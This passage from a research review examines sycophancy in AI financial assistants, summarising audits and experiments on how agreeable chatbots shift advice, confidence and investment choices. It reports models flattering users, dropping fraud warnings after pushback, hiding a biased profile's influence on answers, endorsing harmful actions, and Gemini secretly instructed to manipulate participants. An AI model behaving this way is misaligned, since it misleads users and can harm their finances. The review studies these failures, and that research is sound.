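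When a household's answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Across all 800 households, including those whose answer stayed the same, the average change was 10 to 16 points. Repeating an identical prompt changed the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Some movement is reasonable, because people's attitudes do change. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy measurements:

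λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

- λ is how far an adviser should move its estimate of the client's attitude for each one-level change in the answer.
- ρ is the correlation between the two answers, here 0.47.
- R² is the share of the variation in answers that other facts, such as age and income, can predict, here 0.21.

This gives a λ of about 0.33, so the models should ignore most of a change in the answer. By this standard, they reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. The estimate assumes that most of the changes were noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and probably changed some people's minds. If the answers are more reliable than the correlation indicates, the models overreacted less.

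Warning the models that the client's answer was unreliable also raised their recommended stock allocation for people who had refused all financial risk, from 4% to 22%. Asking the client about the answer worked better. In a scripted test, a simulated client's answer differed by one level from an earlier one, which moved the advice by 33.5 points. After the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points.

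That question would let a client correct a wrongly ticked box, but it would not reveal overconfidence, because a client who wrongly believes that her stocks are safe will confirm her answer. When clients in the test confirmed a change, the models followed it slightly more closely than before.

Claiming experience might also affect the advice an investor gets. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models from 2024 fill in a broker's risk questionnaire as if they were investors. GPT-4o's average risk score was 9.6 when it played an investor with no experience and 26.8 when it played a professional. Part of this gap is automatic, because the questionnaire gives points for investment knowledge. The models were also playing investors rather than advising them, so it is unclear whether an investor who exaggerates her experience would get riskier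 advice.

### When the user states a view

A researcher can separate agreement from learned bias by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Suppose a sensible share of savings in technology stocks would be 15%, but an assistant recommends 30% when the user expresses no view, 40% when the user is enthusiastic and 20% when the user is doubtful. The extra 15 points in the neutral case suggest a learned bias toward technology. The 10-point shifts toward the user's opinion suggest agreement, as long as the user gave no new information.

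Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, used a similar method on questions about companies' financial reports. They work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. They told models that their answer was wrong, suggested a specific wrong answer, or added an invented user profile whose beliefs and past behavior favored a wrong answer. The share of correct answers on one set of questions was:

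| Model | No added pressure | Told it was wrong | Given a wrong answer | Profile favoring a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 resisted direct contradiction, but the profile lowered its accuracy. Irrelevant information lowered accuracy much less, leaving all three models at 83%, so the profile's content must have mattered. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the profile's influence in only about a quarter of its answers, which would make the problem hard for a user to notice. When another model removed biased information beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 67%.

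The profiles were deliberately misleading, so real ones would probably do less harm. On a harder set of questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was about as accurate with the profile as without it. The test also measured accuracy rather than risk, and a wrong answer could lead a user to take either more risk or less. A user who wrongly thinks a company has little debt might buy too much of its stock, but one who overestimates its debt might avoid a good investment.

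AI assistants agreed less with users when giving investment advice. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, ran 3,360 conversations with seven models about twelve investments, from ordinary index funds to obvious frauds. The user asked for an honest assessment in half of the conversations and was already enthusiastic about the investment in the rest.

Users' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings about fraud, as Powdthavee had expected it would. On a scale from 0 to 5, the warnings averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. No model endorsed a fraud in its first answer, while 13–14% of the people who acted as advisers in the same experiment did.

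Some models weakened their warnings when the user pushed back. After one more message, GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.33 points, Llama's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. In one conversation, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and offered a checklist for going ahead after the user claimed to have done research. This resembles the Krafton takeover, where ChatGPT also gave a discouraging first answer before helping.

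The closest these audits come to testing an overconfident user is having the user claim to have done research. This was one of five kinds of pressure, along with enthusiasm, social proof, commitment and appeals to authority, and their effects differed very little. An assistant that gives in may therefore be responding more to the pushback than to the user's apparent confidence.

Assistants are probably least likely to agree in cases of fraud. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to please when the danger is clear. By contrast, an audit of 11 models by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which Powdthavee cites, found that assistants affirmed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. Assistants can also defer to people with a stake in the outcome. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent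 assessing sales leads accepted a sales representative's claims in nearly every case where company records contradicted them.

The audits differ in what they change about the user:

| Audit | What it varies | User's view of an investment or company | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winder and colleagues | Age, willingness to take risks, added instructions | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Past returns and how the prompt presents them | No | No |
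| Choukhmane and colleagues | Real people's prompts, labels for gender and race | Not separately | Not separately |
| Ross and Lo | Finances, goals, experience, risk tolerance | No | No |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Answer to a risk question | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Beliefs and past behavior that favor a wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Powdthavee | Enthusiasm, then pressure to drop a warning | Yes | Only through a claim to have done research |

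None of these tests covers the case that matters most here, a legitimate but risky investment that the user is too sure about. A founder who wants to put her savings into her own company is not being defrauded, and an assistant has no rule for how much is too much. Powdthavee's medium-risk investments, such as a property fund that borrows heavily, come closer. The models' warnings differed much more on these than on the frauds, averaging 3.60 for Claude and 1.93 for Gemini.

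## Experiments on users' confidence

The second link in the chain is the effect of an assistant's agreement on its user's confidence. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different instructions and asking afterward how sure they are. The results depend heavily on which chatbots are compared. If people who talked to an agreeable chatbot end up more confident than people who talked to a critical one, the agreeable chatbot may have raised confidence, the critical one may have lowered it, or both.

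### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the setup in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate one group's views on gun control and question another's. A third group discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

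Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and also lowered certainty. The ordinary chatbot did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer names the control group as the comparison only for the disagreeable chatbot, but the results for the other two are presumably also relative to it.

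These changes are small. Someone who was 70% certain of her view would be about 74% certain after talking to the agreeable chatbot. Without a control group, the effect of agreement on extremity would have looked nearly twice as large, because the gap in extremity between the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots is about 5 points.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots used facts to support or challenge the user's opinion, and others did so without facts. People who heard agreement ended up with more extreme opinions than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots gave facts. This fits the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where adding praise made no clear difference. Validation did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation.

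Users may not notice when a chatbot's facts are one-sided. People in these experiments saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students debug machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which supported their misconceptions. The students did worse with that chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference between the two.

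Greater certainty about gun control does not count as overconfidence, because there is no accuracy score to compare it with. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is closer to overconfidence. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally intelligent, so a real difference in intelligence is an unlikely explanation. This looks like a rise in overplacement, the form of overconfidence that was associated with more trading among Glaser and Weber's online investors. But believing oneself unusually empathetic is very different from believing one can pick stocks.

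### Conflicts with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found much larger effects when people asked about their own behavior. In their audit, 11 models endorsed the writer's behavior 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed harmful actions in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. One statement in that test described a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it.

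Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such endorsement affects users. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where most others would say they were wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. Afterward, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

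| Experiment | Feeling in the right, agreeable versus critical reply | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

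The gaps were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own lives. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither a warm tone nor labeling the reply as human or AI made a significant difference to how right people felt.

All of these figures compare agreement with disapproval. No group went without an adviser or received a neutral reply, which people often took as approval. Some of the gap probably comes from criticism that made people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report an experiment on conflicts that had 1,099 participants and included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, users of the agreeable chatbot blamed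 the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that agreement alone has a smaller effect than the table implies.

People preferred agreeable replies regardless of how those replies affected their judgment. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they rated agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

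### Ordinary and neutral assistants

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of an assistant running on GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. After a simulated user had repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was still right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

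People's confidence changed much less. Two hundred people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become the standard. Their confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. Everyone talked to an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI caused the rise. Three or four exchanges with any partner, human or AI, might make people surer of their views.

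This does not contradict the results on political opinions. The 4-point rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found would be about 0.16 points on this scale, and an experiment with roughly 50 people per version could easily miss a difference of that size. The effect is still small compared with the average rise across all versions, which was more than twice as large.

The accuracy-first version may still have made some people less confident. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with that version and 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary version. But it fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, so drops did not become steadily rarer as the replies became more agreeable. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

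Users rated the accuracy-first version lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. They did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures. On one standard test, the ordinary version already agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, so there may have been little room for more agreement to raise ratings.

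The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues was larger, with 1,364 people, and its neutral chatbot followed the same instructions on tone as its agreeable one. Users of the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their perspectives than users of a challenging chatbot, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Across the experiments, the result follows the comparison:

| Agreeable assistant compared with | Did agreement leave people more certain or convinced? |
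|---|---|
| An assistant that challenges or disapproves | Yes (Rathje and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| An assistant told to put accuracy first | No significant difference on average (Naveed and Fain) |
| A neutral or ordinary assistant | No significant difference (Ibrahim and colleagues, Naveed and Fain) |
| A chat about pets | Yes, by about 4 points (Rathje and colleagues) |

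The relevant comparison depends on the decision. The first row applies to a company choosing between a supportive assistant and a blunt one. Finding out whether asking an AI makes investors more confident than not asking requires a group that didn't use one. The table has no such group, and the closest substitute is the chat about pets.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then asked ChatGPT about the stock while the others discussed it in small groups, and everyone made a second forecast.

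*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the revisions turned out to have made the ChatGPT users' forecasts less accurate and the discussion groups' forecasts more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

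Decimal places are a weak measure of overconfidence, because an executive who forecasts $142.50 may be too sure of the exact price or may just be repeating a figure from ChatGPT's answer. Asking for a range, as the surveys of finance chiefs did, would have been a better test.

The finding on accuracy rests on one stock in one month, so a good month for Nvidia could have reversed it. If both groups' first forecasts had averaged $140, their second forecasts would have averaged $145.11 in the ChatGPT group and $137.80 in the other group. The ChatGPT group's average would then have been closer to the truth if Nvidia had ended the month above about $141.46. Having the executives forecast 50 stocks over several months would have made the result more reliable, whereas increasing their number from 300 to 3,000 would not.

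Discussion with colleagues is also an unusual baseline. It lowered forecasts, which accounts for $2.20 of the $7.31 gap between the groups. No group reconsidered alone, so the experiment didn't test whether a few more minutes to think would have changed executives' forecasts. Colleagues may also have made one another cautious for social reasons, since Çelebi lists fear of looking naive in front of others among the researchers' explanations.

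The researchers also did not vary how agreeable ChatGPT was, so it could have raised forecasts by being optimistic rather than by agreeing with people. Chen and colleagues found that language models extrapolate recent trends and expect returns that are too high, and Nvidia's price had been climbing. The executives' first forecasts could help separate the two explanations. Executives who first expected the price to fall should have become more pessimistic if ChatGPT mainly agreed with people, but should have raised their forecasts if it was optimistic with everyone.

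### Confidence that passes from the AI to the user

The article's summary, reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), suggests another explanation: ChatGPT's "authoritative voice" and detailed answers gave the executives a strong sense of assurance. People might become more confident because an AI sounds sure, whether or not it agrees with them.

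In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to judge, from facts such as age, education and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and to say how confident they were in each answer. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was a simple prediction program, not a chatbot. It showed its answer and confidence only after the participant had answered, and did not adjust either to the participant's response. It was right in 80% of cases, and its average stated confidence was 80.4%.

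Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank when people worked with the AI, and it was still smaller in the last 40 cases than at the start. Accuracy did not improve, and stayed at about 64% when people judged without the AI's help. Confidence moved less toward the AI's in the groups that were told after every case whether they had been right, and no significant effect remained in those groups in the last stage.

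When users' confidence moves toward the AI's, it can rise or fall depending on where they started. If two people are each right 64% of the time, one who moves from 70% to 75% confidence becomes more overconfident, while one who moves from 95% to 90% becomes less so. An AI that reports moderate, well-calibrated confidence could therefore help the most overconfident users, while one that always sounds certain could make nearly anyone more overconfident.

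However, no group in the experiment worked without the AI, and the AI's confidence was about the same for every group. People whose confidence is unusually high or low in one round tend to give more moderate ratings in the next, so some of the convergence might have happened without any AI. Randomly assigning people to a cautious or a confident AI would show whether the AI's confidence changes theirs.

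Two experiments varied the wording of AI answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated their belief in factual claims and their agreement with opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. Koch's review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

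Detail and tone could therefore explain much of what happened to the executives, but they explain the political experiments less well. When Rathje and colleagues had both the agreeable and the disagreeable chatbots give facts, opinions still differed depending on which side the facts supported.

### Which form of overconfidence rises

Most of these experiments measured how sure people were of an opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly studied people's choices, but they also estimated how an assistant affects users' confidence in their initial leaning. Such certainty might lead someone to act, but it does not by itself show overconfidence.

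The results on overplacement conflict. Short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot raised people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such increase after three weeks of conversations about personal matters. They estimated that a typical user of the agreeable chatbot would give herself a higher rating than about 52% of the neutral chatbot's users gave themselves, where 50% means no effect. People rated themselves slightly more favorably than specific people in their lives, but this could easily be chance.

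There is better evidence on overestimation, though it doesn't test the effect of an AI agreeing with users. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems from law school admission tests. In the first, with 246 people, using a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points. An investor could similarly get good analysis from an assistant and still overestimate its quality.

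The evidence is thinnest for overprecision, the form of overconfidence that makes an investment look less risky. It consists mainly of the executives' use of decimals, in an experiment that did not vary how much the AI agreed with users.

### How long the effect lasts

In most of the experiments, people answered the final questions right after a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues followed their participants for three weeks. The groups with a chatbot talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, career decisions and habits. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session, which suggests that repeated agreement did not build up confidence, though they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. One that remembered a user's business plan and praised it every other day might have a different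 effect.

The convergence that Li and colleagues found lasted for 40 questions after the AI's involvement ended, in an experiment designed to take about half an hour. Even an effect that short could matter to someone with a trading app on the same phone as the AI tool. It would matter less to someone buying a company, which takes months and involves other people.

In the three-week experiment, users of the agreeable chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral one, but they were not significantly more certain of their views. The proposed chain from agreement to risky behavior includes increased confidence as a step, but agreement might instead lead people to act because they like the adviser. A study that measured only confidence would not detect this effect.

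### People who start out overconfident

None of these experiments measured people's overconfidence beforehand and then tested whether it changed how strongly they reacted to agreement. Cheng and colleagues came closest, by checking whether the effect depended on demographics, personality or attitudes to AI. It appeared across all kinds of people, but was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, among those with positive attitudes to AI. Overconfident people might be more likely to see an adviser who agrees with them as objective, but the experiments did not test this.

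Other research suggests that overconfident people may react less to AI. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have accepted. This finding leaves open whether such people discount an AI's agreement as readily as its corrections. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but in the logic experiments this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI. The AI seems to have spread overestimation more evenly instead of concentrating it among the people most prone to it.

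## Experiments on users' choices

To find out whether an assistant's agreement changes behavior as well as confidence, researchers have to record what people choose, preferably with money at stake, and compare it with what similar people choose without an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment does this for 30 different decisions.

### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults online. Each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, most of which could affect their pay. In one, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, with a payoff that depended on the fund's value a year later. In others, they chose how much of $3 to give a stranger, decided how many tedious counting jobs to take on, or predicted what a company would earn the next year.

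Each decision had four steps:

1. The participant reads the problem and says which of two directions she is leaning in, such as putting more money in the stock fund or keeping more in savings.
2. A random draw sends her straight to the decision, to a typical assistant, or to a more agreeable one.
3. If she has an assistant, she sends it a message that mentions her leaning, and they chat for about three minutes.
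4. She makes her final choice and rates how certain she is that it is the best one.

Both assistants ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Their instructions were identical except for one sentence, which told the more agreeable assistant to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning." Another language model counted the arguments in each conversation. On average, 62% of the typical assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more agreeable assistant's.

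### Whether the two sides moved apart

If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favor, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several effects at once:

choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × (chat × LeanUp) + β₂ × (chat × LeanDown) + ε

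- LeanUp is 1 for people who lean toward the higher answer, such as more money in stocks, and 0 for everyone else. LeanDown is the reverse.
- Chat is 1 for people who talked to an assistant and 0 for those who did not.
- α is the average choice of people who lean down and have no assistant, and β₀ is how much higher the average is for people who lean up.
- β₁ and β₂ are the assistant's effects on people who lean up and people who lean down.
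- ε covers everything else that affects the choice.

The change in the gap between the two sides is β₁ − β₂, which is positive if they moved apart (divergence) and negative if they moved closer together (convergence). Because the tasks use different units, the results are in standard deviations (SD) of the choices among people without an assistant.

| Compared with no assistant | Typical assistant | More agreeable assistant |
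|---|---|---|
| People leaning up (β₁) | −0.11 SD | No clear effect (−0.01) |
| People leaning down (β₂) | +0.10 SD | No clear effect (+0.02) |
| Gap between the two sides (β₁ − β₂) | −0.22 SD | No clear effect (−0.03) |

Without an assistant, the two sides were 1.03 SD apart, so the typical assistant closed about a fifth of the gap. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It came close to widening significantly only when users decided how much to pay for two bags of coffee, so the portfolio, lottery and stock-forecast tasks showed no clear divergence.

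The more agreeable assistant still shifted people's choices compared with the typical one, leaving those who leaned up about 0.10 SD higher and those who leaned down about 0.08 SD lower. If the amounts invested in the stock fund had a standard deviation of $300, these shifts would be about $30 and $25 out of $1,000. A company that made its assistant this much more agreeable would move users toward their first leanings, but on average they would end up about where they would have been without an assistant.

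Making the assistant more agreeable, by raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, removed most of the convergence between the two sides. If that trend is linear, they would begin to diverge at about 80%. The more agreeable version still narrowed the gap by 0.12 SD with GPT-4o, but had no clear effect with GPT-5.2 (+0.05).

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted the opposite result, that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged this answer.

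### Why the gap narrowed

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something useful from the assistant and, as in their theoretical model, allowed for its bias. The conversations fit this explanation. The gap narrowed more when the assistant mentioned more checkable facts and, on questions with a correct answer, when it gave a number close to that answer. Longer chats did not narrow it more, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

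The share of supporting arguments predicted the size of the gap better than overall agreement did, and flattery predicted it least well, consistent with the number puzzle and the political experiments. But these are correlations, and users helped shape the conversations. Someone who already has doubts may ask about the drawbacks, hear more opposing arguments, and then change her mind for her own reasons.

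Experience with AI may also help. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the typical assistant narrowed the gap by 0.29 SD, compared with 0.07 SD among those who used it less. With the more agreeable assistant, the gap narrowed by 0.12 SD among people who used AI for personal advice, but there was no clear change among those who did not (+0.08 SD). However, people who use AI more often probably differ from others in many other ways.

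### Confidence and accuracy

Both assistants made people more certain of their final choices:

| Compared with no assistant | Typical assistant | More agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the choice, on questions with a correct answer | +0.16 SD | +0.17 SD |
| Certainty about the choice, on other questions | +0.13 SD | +0.20 SD |
| Average error, on questions with a correct answer | −0.12 SD | −0.10 SD |
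| Gap between the two sides' confidence that the higher answer was right | −0.07 SD | +0.12 SD |

Greater accuracy justifies some of the added certainty among users of the typical assistant, but there is weaker evidence that it does so among users of the more agreeable one. With adjustment for differences between people and tasks, users of the more agreeable assistant were 0.17 SD more certain than without an assistant, but their errors were only 0.04 SD smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

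This could indicate overprecision, since people reported how sure they were that the best answer lay within a narrow range around their own. However, the difference in accuracy between the two assistants could be due to chance. The gain in certainty and the fall in error also have different units, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. A better test would compare how certain people said they were with how often their range contained the correct answer.

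The last row of the table is more worrying because the more agreeable assistant made people surer that the direction they first favored was right, even though it left the two sides' choices about as far apart as they would have been without it. Measuring only choices would not have revealed this. The result is also slight evidence against the idea that confidence leads to risk, since people became surer of their side without choosing more extreme answers. Over weeks, though, confidence might lead to more risk if, for example, a founder who feels surer of her plan stops looking for problems with it.

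### Convergence is not lower risk

The gap between two investors' shares in stocks can shrink even when both take more risk. If an eager investor raises her share from 70% to 75% and a cautious one raises his from 30% to 45%, the gap falls from 40 points to 30, but their average share rises from 50% to 60%.

In the five tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann classed as financial, the typical assistant shifted both sides in the same direction. People who leaned up chose answers 0.17 SD lower than they would have without it. The estimate for people who leaned down was also slightly negative (−0.02 SD), though too small to distinguish from zero. But a lower answer meant something different in each task:

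- putting less money in the stock fund
- predicting a smaller gain for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies
- taking money now instead of waiting a week for 2% more
- paying less extra for a hybrid car
- giving a lower estimate of someone's tax bill

Only the stock fund choice directly involves investment risk, so the combined result does not show that the assistant made people more cautious.

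The seven tasks about risk have a similar problem. In one, people say how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a 50% chance of winning $3, and a higher answer shows more willingness to take risks. In another, they say how likely a $3 prize would have to be before they would give up a guaranteed 30 cents for it, and a higher answer shows less willingness. Averaging the two answers could hide a real change in risk taking.

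Conlon and Schwardmann could recode these tasks so that a higher number always means more risk. The portfolio task alone had too few participants to settle the question. About 500 people did it, roughly 170 in each condition, so a simple comparison of the average amounts invested would have a margin of error of about 0.2 SD, which is larger than most of the effects in the experiment.

Two of the published conversations about the portfolio task show how agreement can support either caution or risk. A participant who leaned toward savings told the typical assistant that a 15% fall in the fund would bother them. The assistant suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 of the $1,000 in the fund. The more agreeable assistant told another participant, who leaned toward the fund, that it was great to be considering options that suited their goals. When the participant asked what would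 happen if the market did badly, the assistant suggested that an even split might give them "some peace of mind." The participant put $650 in the fund.

The experiment also did not measure who was overconfident beforehand, because people rated their certainty only after making each choice. A rough measure might still be possible, since everyone made three or four decisions without an assistant. About six in ten people should, by chance, have had at least one such decision with a correct answer, so their certainty could be compared with their accuracy. One question is too few to classify a person reliably, but the data might show a large difference between more and less overconfident users.

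Most participants had also held their initial leaning for only about a minute, and it usually concerned a small sum. A founder who has worked on a business plan for two years has much more reason to defend it. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement may have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identities.

### Whether users want more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether companies were making their assistants steadily more agreeable, which would make the results less reassuring. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's typical assistant, and all were less one-sided than the more agreeable one. One-sidedness showed no clear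 trend after 2024.

This comparison used only each model's first reply to a short message from a stranger. It would not detect an assistant that becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on, or one that remembers how attached a user is to her business.

Participants did not prefer the more agreeable assistant, although such a preference could push companies toward more agreement. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again, knowing that their answer might determine which one they got. They rated the more agreeable assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. All three differences are tiny. The model mattered more, since people were about 5 percentage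 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but the studies of users' preferences differ in both their topics and their comparisons:

| Experiment | Topic | Options | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | Agreement or disapproval | Agreement |
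| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal matters | Agreeable, neutral or challenging | Agreeable (54.6% chose it) |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Accuracy-first, ordinary or sycophantic | Ordinary over accuracy-first, but not sycophantic over ordinary |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Typical or more agreeable | Typical, by a small margin |

The simplest explanation is that people like some agreement but do not always want more. They dislike an adviser who disapproves of them, and get little from one who agrees more than assistants already do. If so, a company would lose users by making its assistant blunt, but would gain few by making it more flattering. Optimizing for engagement might therefore keep sycophancy at about its current level.

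Early reactions to OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggest, however, that people may want more agreement in other settings. This may be especially true of personal subjects. Someone who asks whether her own company is a good investment may be more like a person asking who was right in an argument than a participant deciding how many counting jobs to do, because an unwelcome answer to either question reflects on the person asking.

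### An assistant with instructions to persuade

Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments to find out whether an AI can change people's minds when its instructions tell it to. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One of the three topics was finance. Participants divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns. They then learned more about the funds in one of three ways:

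- Some talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one of the funds and to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear.
- Others talked to Gemini when it had the same kind of secret goal but no instructions to manipulate, and orders not to deceive them or make things up.
- The rest read a set of cards whose arguments also favored one fund.

Afterward, participants divided the money again. They then received a bonus of about a dollar and could keep it or invest some of it in the strategy they had just chosen. They believed their investment might double, stay the same or halve. In fact, Akbulut and colleagues never invested the bonuses, and told participants so at the end.

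People who talked to Gemini were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the fund it favored, and more likely to invest their bonus. Instructing Gemini to manipulate people made no significant difference to either result. Gemini outperformed the cards by more in finance than in health or public policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details, so some of the effect may come from the format rather than skillful persuasion.

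The bonus decision directly measures risk taking, and participants thought the money was real. But the extra risk was not necessarily excessive. If doubling, staying the same and halving were equally likely, each dollar invested would return about $1.17 on average. The main results also combine people whom Gemini steered toward the risky fund with those it steered toward the safe one, so they do not show that Gemini made portfolios riskier overall.

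Gemini also argued for its assigned fund regardless of what the user thought, which is persuasion rather than sycophancy. For participants who already favored that fund, though, arguing for it also meant agreeing with them. The conversation was more likely than the cards to lead participants to put more money in the fund if they already favored it or had no preference. The effect was larger when Gemini was instructed to manipulate.

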